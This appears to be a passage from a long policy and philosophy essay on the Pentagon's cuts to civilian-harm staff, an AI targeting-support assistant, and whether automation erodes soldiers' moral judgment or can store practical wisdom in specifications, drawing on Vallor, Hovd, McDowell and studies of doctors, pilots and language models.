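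| Learn where civilians are | Specialists at each command | Most commands kept one adviser or none |
| Question the target | Red teams, whose job is to challenge a plan's assumptions, and an Army course to train them | The Army stopped funding the instructors |
| Investigate reported harm | Assessment teams at commands | Central Command's civilian harm staff fell to one person |
| Compare incidents | A shared database | The Army stopped funding it before delivery |
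| Change rules and training | The Center and a senior steering committee | The Center lost most of its staff, and the committee had not met since December 2024 |

The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department had mostly or partly completed every objective by February 2025 but had fully completed none by the September deadline. The military also lost a planned database that was meant to replace scattered records and help the Center with three of its nine legal duties. The database was not yet a working tool. The inspector general described it in one part of the report as on track for October 2025, but added in an appendix that users who tested it had found it unusable.

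The staff cuts may have contributed to the civilian deaths that followed. In the spring of 2025, an air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count, and the Minab school strike came the next year. ProPublica's sources said a full staff would have checked and updated the list of protected sites before the war with Iran. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by a member of Hunke's organization, also argues that losing these teams made errors from outdated information more likely. This is plausible, and Central Command had predicted the danger before either campaign. But the number of strikes also rose sharply, and Hegseth was loosening other restraints, so the death tolls can't isolate the effect of the cuts, just as the UN's counts couldn't isolate the effect of McChrystal's directive.

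The effect on learning is easier to see. In May 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later, he told a House committee that staff had spent the weekend assessing the reports and had matched only the Minab strike to American munitions. That finding may be correct, but a weekend is a short time to examine so many reports, and the first assessment of Azizabad was very wrong.

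### An AI assistant built on the Center's material

The Center helped develop software while its staff shrank. According to The Intercept, the Center used Maven to advance a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of where civilians are. It also built a prototype assistant by adding its civilian harm data to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used. The assistant helps military staff analyze information about civilians during an operation. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97%, and several more units have asked for it.

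At that rate, an assessment that used to take ten hours would take 18 minutes. This could save lives, because a targeting staff with only half an hour might otherwise skip the assessment. One defense official told The Intercept that the Maven tool gave civilians a "better layer of protection." But the 97% figure measures only speed, and no one has published a comparison of the assistant's accuracy with the specialists'. An exercise also has no real civilians whose behavior would show whether an assessment was right.

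The assistant also helps with only part of the work. Its analysis of the civilian environment mainly helps people foresee harm. Finding out afterwards who died, and why the staff had expected otherwise, is a separate job. If a market moves to a new street and a strike kills shoppers there, the assistant can account for the mistake only after someone discovers it and adds it to the data. A few specialists could maintain such a tool for a while, but the investigations that would supply new lessons have slowed or stopped.

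This case gives only indirect support to the claim that automation erodes judgment. The claim's third premise is that machines take over the decisions through which people learn, but that did not happen here. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on the use of force, and most of the Center's staff were gone by the time the assistant appeared. The Center would probably have lost them even if language models did not exist.

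The case supports the fourth premise better, because it shows that an army can lose the people who correct its rules while still using their material. The assistant could also make that loss harder to reverse, because an official deciding whether to restore a specialist's post can now point to software that seems to do the same work in 3% of the time. There is no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon has made this argument. Alternatively, a larger staff could use the assistant for routine assessments and spend the time saved on investigations.

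### The Pentagon's position and the plan to rebuild

The Pentagon maintains that it is obeying the law. In a December 2025 reply to the inspector general, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance and thought the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general answered that having an official and a staff is not enough, because the law also requires the official to oversee compliance and gives the Center specific tasks. The inspector general has the better argument, because Colby's reading would let the department comply with a Center that had one employee and did none of those tasks.

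Colby had promised reviews of the Center by the end of January 2026 and of the wider policy by the end of the year. Democratic lawmakers complained in a July 5 letter (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026) that the review of the Center was overdue and asked how many people still worked on civilian harm.

By then, Colby had proposed a partial reversal. Defense One reports that an April memo to Hegseth recommended rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. Regional commands could restore their teams, and the Center would move to the Joint Staff from the Army, which had wanted to close it. The commanders whom Hegseth had polled in 2025 supported the plan. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reported that Hegseth had not approved it as of August 31. In September, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections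 for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States would not send a delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group it had helped to found.

If Hegseth approves the 70 posts, filling them may take a long time. The first round of hiring was slow partly because the military had no career track for this work and no standard way to identify people who could do it. The action plan was supposed to create both, but the department had not finished either when the work stopped.

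## What happens to the judgment when machines take over the decisions

The Pentagon lost most of its civilian harm specialists because officials cut their posts. An army could lose the same kind of knowledge through automation without anyone deciding to give it up. The staff would keep their jobs and the machines would keep working, but each year fewer people would be able to tell a bad strike from a good one.

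### Vallor's argument

The usual word for this is *deskilling*. It goes back to Harry Braverman, who in 1974 described how machines and new management methods took skilled work away from craftsmen. *Moral deskilling* is the loss of moral skill that follows when people no longer do the work through which they acquired it. Vallor argues that automation could do this to soldiers:

1. Acting well in war takes moral skill as well as good intentions. A soldier who sincerely wants to spare civilians will still fail if he can't see what a situation calls for.
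2. People acquire this skill through repeated practice. They start by copying someone who already has it, and they learn from mistakes and correction. Studying ethics or the laws of war isn't enough.
3. In war, the practice that matters is deciding whom to attack, when, and with how much force.
4. Automation takes over these decisions.
5. Supervising the machines is a poor substitute. A supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or may be watching hundreds of drones at once. Vallor suspects that such people will have less discretion than air traffic controllers.
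6. So soldiers will lose moral skill, along with the virtues that depend on it, unless armies take steps to prevent it.

Vallor says that whether a particular technology deskills anyone is an empirical question, and notes that computers freed many office workers for more demanding tasks. She also concedes that an army can deskill its officers without machines, by replacing their reasoning with templates and decision trees, and that some commanders never had the skill. She worries about a chain of command in which nobody has that skill, because even good rules of engagement need someone who can apply them well.

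Suppose software defending a government network requests a human supervisor's permission to counterattack. If software has made all such decisions for years, Vallor asks, "how would such a supervisor ever become qualified to make that judgment"? In her view, people deserve the authority to override a decision only if they have made many similar ones and learned from the results.

This is too strong as a general rule. People can overrule a machine without sharing its skill if they know a fact that it lacks. A clerk with a recent photograph could have stopped the strike on the school in Minab without ever having chosen a target. But Vallor's question is a good one when a supervisor has the same facts as the machine and simply thinks the expected harm is excessive, because she then has only her own judgment to set against its answer.

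Vallor's main concern is soldiers' character. She compares moral skill to craftsmanship, and thinks it would be sad if people could no longer make beautiful things, even if machines made them just as well. She grants, for the sake of argument, that robots might one day make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. Losing that skill would still matter to her, because military virtue restrains soldiers, lets enemies recognize each other as honorable, and helps civilians welcome soldiers home.

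Vallor is concerned with soldiers' virtues. The claim tested here is narrower and concerns the knowledge people need to specify, audit and correct machines. An army that kept 200 officers in constant practice might have enough expertise to look after its machines while its other soldiers lost the virtues Vallor cares about. Another army might produce brave and compassionate soldiers who don't know that irrigation pipes on a trailer look like a rocket launcher from above.

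### Forgetting, never learning, and not asking

An army can lose its moral judgment if the officers who used to make the decisions forget how, if newcomers never learn, or if the institution stops asking anyone to use it.

Forgetting is the most familiar of these and probably the easiest to repair, since people can usually recover some of a lost skill with practice. It also affects only those who once had the skill, and they eventually leave the military.

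Suppose a targeting staff loses 15% of its members every year and replaces them. If everyone is equally likely to leave, the share of the original staff still there after n years is

0.85ⁿ

After five years, 44% of the original staff remain, after ten about 20%, and after twenty about 4%. If software took over the staff's decisions at the start, then after ten years four out of five members would never have done the work without it, and the rest would be ten years out of practice. Officers in a real army change posts faster than this, but many stay in the service, where a headquarters could still call on them.

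Even if software leaves some decisions to people, newcomers may get too little practice to learn. Suppose 50 officers decide 1,000 strikes a year, or 20 each, and an officer needs about 60 decisions to become good at it. Newcomers then need three years. If software settles 90% of the cases, each officer decides two a year and would need thirty years. With 15% annual turnover, the average officer stays less than seven years and leaves after about 13 decisions. Officers may learn more from each remaining case because these cases are harder, but an officer who has seen few ordinary compounds will struggle to notice what is odd about an unusual one.

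An institution can stop consulting its people's moral judgment long before they lose it. A staff might meet every morning to argue about each proposed target, then come to see the meeting as a waste of time once software supplies a ranked list. If the meetings stopped, the officers would know as much as they did the week before, but nobody would hear their doubts. The analyst who flagged the school in Minab in 2019 had the knowledge that mattered, but the note went unread, so refresher training would not have helped.

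### What doctors and pilots lose

The best recent evidence about forgetting comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarizes a study of four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

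A drop of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but the study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. For example, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference can't explain the drop, but others might. Zhou also points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount, and detection of advanced adenomas didn't change.

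A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

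| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after it arrived or was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the Norwegian changes between the first and last phases was statistically significant. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. But the trial can't rule out a modest loss, since the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% drop in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI held steady after the technology was introduced, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

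Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss could be a temporary effect of working with AI. Zhou mentions a separate experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping them. If that is the cause, the Polish doctors still knew what an adenoma looked like but had developed a bad habit of looking around the screen less.

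An army would probably be more like the Polish centers, because it would keep using the machine and fall back on people when the machine failed. A temporary loss would then still be present whenever people had to take over. It would matter much less to someone writing a specification, who needs to know what to look for and has time to look.

The wider medical evidence is thin. In the October review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) relies on the Polish study alone for evidence that doctors lose skill at working unaided, and classes such findings as signals that still need testing.

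Pilots have lived with automation for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues examined how its prolonged use affects manual flying. Werfelman (2015) reports that 16 airline pilots flew routine and nonroutine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practiced, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

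*Flying the Needles* (2016) reached a different conclusion about hand skills. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach. Precision differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice, and long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse. The study compared different pilots at one time, so age or type of aircraft may explain some of the gap.

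The mental skills in the Casner study are closer to a targeting officer's work than manual flying is, so its result is more worrying than a loss of manual skill would have been. The researchers thought that keeping those mental skills might depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. Casner told Inside Science that "the more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets," because pilots have less and less to do with the flying. If so, a targeting system that is nearly always right could be worse for its supervisors' skills than one that makes a mistake every day.

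### Patriot crews, and the missing measurement

The closest military case involves the Patriot, a highly automated American air defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. It published *Patriot Wars* by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. Hawley (2017) faults the Army for automating the work without thinking through what remained for people to do, and for relying on routine drills that did not prepare crews to supervise the machine.

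These accidents are better evidence about whether newcomers develop judgment than about whether experienced soldiers lose it, because crews who had only ever learned the drills had no deeper skill to lose. But two accidents with several causes can't show how much the training contributed, and nobody can compare these crews with similar ones who had decided every engagement for themselves. The crews' mistakes were also in identifying aircraft, not in deciding how much civilian harm to accept.

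Nobody appears to have measured whether soldiers lose moral skill when machines take over their decisions. The studies of doctors and pilots measured perception, control and navigation, which are much easier to score than a judgment of proportionality. Researchers could still test part of the question by giving officers the same cases before automation and five years after, then checking whether their estimates of civilian harm had become less accurate or whether they had begun to overlook factors that should matter.

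These experiments also didn't follow anyone who learned the job with the machine from their first day. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. The claim most needs evidence about people who started with the machine, because after ten years they will make up most of a targeting staff.

### Hovd's objection

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks Vallor is wrong about where the loss occurs. Vallor's argument works only if soldiers must learn military virtue in war, which would make it a separate kind of virtue with little connection to ordinary decency. Hovd finds this implausible because the average modern soldier sees far too little combat to form a habit from it, so any moral skill soldiers show must come largely from elsewhere.

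One of Hovd's examples is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, Thompson landed between American troops and the villagers they were trying to kill. He had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a Boy Scout and an active member of the Episcopal church. Hovd suggests that someone with that background might be able to supervise autonomous weapons too.

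Hovd also retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger. In 2004, on the Afghan border with Pakistan, a girl of five or six walked toward Scharre's sniper team with some goats, apparently to report its position to the Taliban. Scharre believes she was a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her.

These examples are convincing about clear wrongs, since no one needs combat experience to know that soldiers shouldn't massacre villagers or shoot a small girl. But Scharre's team needed some experience to realize that the girl was scouting for the Taliban, just as the sergeant on the ridge needed it to recognize that two farmers were clearing a ditch. The first premise, that specifications draw on practiced judgment, is mostly about cases like the sergeant's, in which a decent person who doesn't know what to look for may kill the wrong people.

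Hovd also has a political objection. If only war can teach the standard, civilians have no basis for judging the military, and Congress is no better placed to do so than an unqualified supervisor of robots. This is a good reason to reject the extreme version of Vallor's view, but a weaker objection to a moderate one. Legislators can forbid a kind of attack, or decide how many civilian deaths are too many, without being able to assess a particular strike, though they need somebody who can assess it and tell them the truth.

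In Hovd's own theory, military virtue depends partly on the institution through which soldiers act. A basketball player can lose an advantage overnight if the league changes its rules, although his body and training haven't changed. New weapons can similarly reduce officers' virtue without any change in the officers themselves. Drones made air strikes cheaper and safer for the side using them, so the United States could carry out many more. American officials defended these strikes as targeted and proportionate. But people in the affected areas also had to live with armed aircraft constantly overhead, a burden that an assessment of a single strike does not include. Hovd thinks nobody in the system may have had a wide enough view to notice the change, and so expects the loss of virtue mainly among leaders.

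If Hovd is right, keeping operators in practice won't be enough. An officer who has carefully approved 20 strikes a year knows a lot about individual strikes but very little about what 340 a day do to a country. Neither veterans nor records of their past decisions can supply that knowledge. This problem could occur alongside Vallor's, leaving an army with leaders who don't understand the new scale of its attacks and a staff that can no longer assess any individual attack.

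Hovd also makes a point that threatens the fifth premise, that stored specifications can't make up for the loss. On this view, it is mostly unobjectionable for ethical knowledge to move from soldiers' intuitions into technology and procedures, as long as the institution keeps it. If all of it can move, soldiers could forget it without affecting the machines.

### Is deskilling the right word?

*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (Guha and Galliott, 2023) agrees that the question is important but argues that the concept of de-skilling may be the wrong tool for it. Hovd's reading of Braverman suggests one reason. Braverman was describing a shift of power from workers to owners and managers. A factory's total knowledge could grow while the machinists' share shrank, because engineers had the rest. By analogy, an army's moral knowledge might simply move to its programmers. Vallor replies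 that programmers have no practice through which to acquire it. They could get much of it by interviewing veterans, but only while there are veterans left.

Guha and Galliott also object that the debate confuses "the warrior" with "the soldier." The distinction could matter because the personal honor of someone who fights hand to hand and the duties of a staff officer call for different skills. Drone warfare may require little of a warrior's courage but still require an officer who can weigh civilian harm, so the officer's skill is the one to worry about for specification.

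Finally, they object that the worry depends on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons. That was a fair objection to the 2013 paper in which Vallor asks readers to imagine machines with moral intelligence. It is less fair now, at least for decision support, because officers already review targets that Maven proposes.

Another critic expects soldiers to end up "differently skilled," as doctors did when scans replaced some physical examinations. Vallor (2014) accepts this possibility in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, arguing that technology could also teach people new moral skills, although she doubts that market and cultural forces favor this. New skills would help the people who look after the machines only if they were the relevant ones. An officer who becomes expert at spotting software faults has learned a useful skill, but not how to judge whether six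 deaths are too many.

Soldiers might also be better off without some of this practice. *A Taste of Armageddon* treats moral injury, the lasting harm that killing can do to those who kill, as a deterioration of character, and considers whether autonomous weapons could reduce it. In the 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, more combat was associated with more mistreatment of civilians. Automating some of the killing might therefore leave an army with more decent soldiers, even if fewer of them had this practice.

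### Drone pilots in Ukraine, and Güneysu's reply

In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that military virtue still matters, against philosophers who think remote warfare has made it obsolete. These philosophers claim that a pilot in no danger needs no courage and can't feel real compassion for a shape on a screen, so clear rules should replace virtue. Rebera and Wood answer that courage includes facing disgrace or guilt, that loyalty doesn't require standing next to one's comrades, and that interpreting rules takes good judgment. They also think that remote pilots have more time to deliberate than soldiers under fire, and that armies should therefore expect better decisions from them.

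The main evidence cited for mercy is a 2023 incident in which Ukrainian drones hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through the trenches. Anitin came out with raised hands and pleaded to live. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred, and they decided to take him prisoner. The pilot who first made contact said afterward that he had felt sorry for Anitin even though he was an enemy.

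One surrender shows that a drone pilot can be merciful, but not how often pilots are. It also has little bearing on Vallor's argument, because people made every important decision that day. The drone put distance between the pilot and Anitin, but the pilot still had to decide what to do, and deciding gave him practice. If software had flown the drone and recognized raised hands as a surrender, Anitin might still have survived, but no pilot would have had to weigh the risk of a trick. Rebera and Wood do see a danger in automation. They warn that people may trust a machine's data too much and their comrades too little, and they want soldiers to learn how to question its assessments of proportionality.

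Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), defends Vallor against these doubts. He argues that being "differently skilled" is no comfort, since it can mean being less skilled. He answers the charge of speculation by pointing out that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, and that it would be natural for it to happen in armies too. He also draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued that ordinary people come to take part in massacres when an authority approves the killing, routine makes it unnecessary to think, and the victims stop seeming human. Güneysu thinks a trusted machine can create all three conditions, because operators treat its proposals like orders from a veteran and see its targets as numbers.

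Güneysu finds early signs of this in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham, citing sources in the Israeli military, reported that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked, mostly checking that the target was male. Güneysu also points to soldiers who mocked the dead and to the demolition of buildings for the camera.

The 20 seconds are good evidence for the third premise, that automation removes practice, because an officer can't exercise much judgment in that time. But they aren't evidence that the officer had lost the ability to judge, since the same officer might have decided well with ten minutes and an order to be careful. The mockery is even harder to interpret. The soldiers who did it weren't necessarily using Lavender, and Güneysu also mentions permissive rules of engagement and older attitudes in the force as causes. Anger after the Hamas attack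 of October 2023 is another obvious cause. Güneysu concedes that more research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanization comes from AI.

The argument from civilian work is also weaker than Güneysu suggests. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results, the studies of pilots differ on which skills fade, and none of them measured moral judgment. People who stop making a kind of decision will probably get worse at it, but nobody knows how quickly moral judgment would decline, or how much of it comes from upbringing and so would survive.

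### Which decisions people practiced enough

Automation can only erode a skill that people had, and both sides tend to skip the question of whether soldiers had it. Most soldiers see little combat, as Hovd points out, so for some military decisions they never had many chances to develop the skill.

| Decision | How often people made it before automation | What they could learn from the result |
|---|---|---|
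| Shooting down an incoming missile | Rarely outside exercises | Whether they hit it, which testers can measure anyway |
| Firing or holding fire on patrol | Often in a few violent districts, almost never for most soldiers | More from wrongly holding fire than from wrongly shooting |
| Approving a planned strike on a building | Often, but only for a small number of staff | A lot if someone investigated, otherwise very little |
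| Accepting heavy civilian losses to destroy a major target | Seldom, and mostly at senior levels | How many people died, but not whether that was excessive |
| Counterattacking a hostile computer network | Hardly ever | Little, since the effects may stay hidden |

Vallor's network example is a poor case of deskilling, because few people had the skill before the software existed. Her question about the supervisor is just as pressing there, but returning the decisions to humans would not restore expertise that was never common.

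Her argument fits planned strikes best. Targeting staffs in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria decided on such strikes often enough to learn from them, and where someone investigated, they had a fair chance of finding out what they had done. The argument fits patrols next best, since the skill there is real but unevenly spread, and some of what soldiers learned is bad.

Planned strikes are also attractive to automate. Software saves the most labor where a staff makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times, and the records of those decisions can be used to train a model. So armies have the most reason to automate the decisions that gave their officers the most practice. Commanders would probably still make the rare and terrible decisions themselves, such as whether to bomb a headquarters under an apartment block. But many of the officers who now make those decisions spent years on smaller strikes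 first, and their successors may not have that experience.

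## Whether practical wisdom can be stored in a specification

An army with fewer officers who can judge a strike might try to rely on the judgment it has already written down or trained into its software. According to the claim's fifth premise, this would not be enough. Hovd thinks most ethical knowledge can be stored safely, but many philosophers have argued that the most important part, *practical wisdom*, can't. Practical wisdom, the usual translation of the Greek *phronesis*, is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. These philosophers doubt that it is *codifiable*, meaning that someone could state it in full as rules that a person without the relevant judgment could apply correctly.

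### Why rules seem to fall short

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. Practical wisdom deals with particular facts like this, which people learn through experience. Aristotle thinks this is why young people can be good at geometry but not practically wise. Telling a soldier to do what a wise commander would do is correct but useless, like telling a patient to take whatever a doctor would prescribe.

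Aristotle adds that pleasure and pain can ruin people's judgment about what to do, though not their judgment about triangles. This fits the 2006 survey from Iraq, in which troops who had lost a comrade reported more mistreatment of civilians. He also says, with little argument, that practical wisdom can't be forgotten. If so, an army would lose it because newcomers never acquired it, not because veterans forgot it. But his claim may be true of a person's character and false of the ability to notice details, which character needs.

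The best-known modern argument comes from McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell treats this sensitivity as a sort of perception that can't be separated from the other virtues. Sometimes the important fact about a decision is that one person has a right to it, even though it will upset another, so nobody can be reliably kind without also recognizing what is fair. For example, a sergeant who wants to help a wounded enemy has to see whether sending a medic would be fair to the medic. If this is right, engineers can't store mercy in one module and fairness in another and expect the system to judge well.

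McDowell then imagines someone trying to write down everything that virtue requires. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong to the person who wrote them. He need not have changed his mind, because the rules never fully captured what he thought. This is an appeal to experience more than a proof, but most people who have written rules for others will recognize the experience.

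McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to challenge the view that consistent behavior must come from some rule, even one nobody has found yet. A man told to keep adding 2 writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008. His answers up to 1000 fit both adding 2 and whatever he was really doing. Similarly, a weapon that passes 3,000 tests could still give a next answer that its testers would call wrong. The same is true of a lieutenant who has passed all her exams, but McDowell doesn't conclude that people are unreliable. He thinks they keep agreeing because they share interests, feelings and a sense of which things are alike. A machine may not share these, and might diverge from people in a case nobody thought to test.

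*Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout on the paper, applies this to hard cases, in which two people may give each other all their reasons and still disagree, until one can only say, "You just don't see it." If the right answer followed from rules they both accepted, one of them would have reasoned badly, and the case would not really be hard. The officers who understood proportionality equally well but disagreed about how many deaths were too many may have been in this situation. But there may also have been no single right answer for them to see.

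The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a different point, about what people can put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out how cyclists stay upright. They steer into each fall along a curve, and for a given angle of tilt

curvature ∝ 1 / speed²

Cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off. But an engineer could use it to build a bicycle that balances itself. So experts' inability to state what they know doesn't show that a machine can't have that knowledge. Polanyi's other favorite example was recognizing a face. People do this without being able to say how, and machines have since learned to do it too.

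The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart studied how people acquire skills, partly for the US Air Force. Beginners follow rules that they can apply without understanding the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed. Experts have met so many situations that they simply see what to do. When asked for their rules, they tend to give the ones they learned as beginners. In one of the brothers' examples, flight instructors taught students to scan the instruments in a fixed order but followed no fixed order themselves. A specification based on what experts say could therefore contain beginners' rules mistaken for expert judgment, although interviews about real incidents recover some of what is missing.

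Dreyfus mainly attacked software that ran on explicit rules, but he also worried that networks that learn from examples might generalize in a way no person would. He and his brother told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. This is close to the worry about the man adding 2, except that engineers can test for it.

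### The argument of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied these ideas to autonomous weapons. They gave two arguments, which are easy to run together. One is about codifiability:

1. Fighting justly takes moral judgment about whom to kill.
2. A machine follows its designers' instructions, so it could exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment were codifiable.
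3. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
4. So an autonomous weapon can't exercise moral judgment, and will sometimes kill the wrong people even when it has the facts right.

The three philosophers distinguish moral mistakes from empirical and practical ones. A drone makes an empirical mistake if it takes a crane for a rocket launcher, a practical mistake if it identifies a launcher correctly but fires too late and hits the bus behind it, and a moral mistake if it correctly identifies a five-year-old girl as a Taliban lookout and kills her. They accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers. For the third step they rely on McDowell and others who distrust moral rules, but they add that many defenders of moral rules also think applying them takes judgment.

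Their other argument grants, for the sake of discussion, that the machine never attacks anyone it shouldn't:

1. It is wrong, at least in one respect, to kill in war without acting for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires or similar attitudes.
3. Machines don't have them.
4. So there is always something wrong with sending an autonomous weapon to kill.

To support the first step, they imagine a racist who joins the army to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who fights in a just war and kills only lawful targets. Most people would not want him sent, even though nobody could fault his conduct. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier, who isn't moved by moral reasons at all. They don't think the objection is always decisive, because it could be outweighed if a weapon made far fewer mistakes than people. They also accept the odd consequence that a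 smart landmine that spares civilians is open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine.

Only the codifiability argument is about whether a specification can store practical wisdom. A separate objection is that even if an army wrote a perfect specification, the machine would not act for reasons of its own. If that objection fails, the specification may still leave out something important.

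The objection about reasons looks weaker. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that real soldiers are not guaranteed to act for the right reasons, so by this standard it would be better to send weapons that can't act for the wrong ones. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler answers a similar worry by arguing that weapons have never needed intentions, because intent belongs to the people who authorize force. That seems right for a missile aimed at a particular building, but less so for a drone that a commander releases over a valley. She has a reason to attack launchers, but no reason that concerns the particular man the drone finds beside one.

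### Laws, learned models and "good enough"

The obvious reply to the codifiability argument is that people already store moral judgment in laws and professional codes. When airmen began to parachute from burning planes, it was unclear whether other pilots were allowed to shoot them on the way down. Article 42 of Additional Protocol I now forbids it. Once an airman lands, he must have a chance to surrender unless he is clearly doing something hostile. The article does not protect paratroopers. A nineteen-year-old soldier can apply most of these rules without ever having thought about the moral question behind them.

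Rules can even capture something that McDowell considers a mark of virtue. He thinks that in the right circumstances, a courageous person stops counting danger as a reason at all, rather than weighing it against duty. The law treats surrender in much the same way, since the advantage of killing a general doesn't count once he has surrendered, however large it is. A flat prohibition stores this well, and the ethical governor included several such prohibitions.

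Aristotle regarded lawmaking as a form of practical wisdom. But he thought that a law framed in general terms will sometimes go wrong, and that a decent judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Laws work partly because their readers can make such corrections. How much guidance a law gives therefore depends on the reader's judgment, and a machine that takes the words literally gets less from them than a soldier does.

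A stronger reply is that the second step of the argument is wrong, because a learned model doesn't need anyone to state the rules. If judging whether a man is surrendering is at all like recognizing a face, a model might learn it from people who can't explain how they do it.

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, allow for the sake of argument that a system trained on many praiseworthy decisions might become as good as a nice teenager, who means well and has sound habits. They deny that it could be wise. A wise adult knows when to break a rule and what to do instead, and they think combat calls for that judgment.

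Their most interesting argument concerns conflicts between values. Suppose engineers train a system on examples of respect for individuals and of fairness across a population. The two will conflict in some decisions about medical resources, and something has to determine which takes priority. A third set of examples might settle this, but that set may need ranking against others. The military triage systems that can imitate many different profiles also lack a way to determine which one takes priority.

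But people face the same regress, because they don't have a final principle for ranking their principles either. Groff and Symons answer that wise people have a power of judgment that does not consist of regular responses to types of situation. This nearly settles the question by definition, because a trained model can't have practical wisdom if practical wisdom is by nature something that no set of regularities can capture. An army needs to know whether the model would spare the same people as a wise officer, and the definition doesn't answer that. Their main example of a trained system, the DeepMind chatbot Sparrow, is also a poor guide to current models, because it dates from 2022 and followed 19 rules that it could not weigh against each other.

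Later models could do some of this weighing. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave six models short moral cases and asked them to list the relevant features, divide 100 points of importance among them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion, and identify missing information. Nearly 1,200 people then compared pairs of answers, some written by models and some by people. On 12 cases from published research, no model did significantly worse than the human answers at any of the five tasks. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases with fewer loaded words and more irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the human answers at identifying the relevant features, and two of those three also did worse at weighting them.

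The differences were modest. The lowest-rated model at finding relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a score of β = −0.35. In the statistical model that the researchers used, the chance that a judge prefers its answer to the human one is

1 / (1 + e^0.35) ≈ 41%

where 50% would mean no difference. None of the models was significantly worse at combining its reasons into a clear conclusion. This counts against the idea that trained models can't weigh competing considerations. They mostly had trouble seeing what was relevant in the first place, which is the part that Aristotle and McDowell thought was hardest to put into rules.

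The test can't show whether any of the models was wise, though. The judges were ordinary people, and they rated professional philosophers no higher than everyone else. That may mean moral perception is common, as Hovd would expect, or that the judges couldn't recognize unusually good answers.

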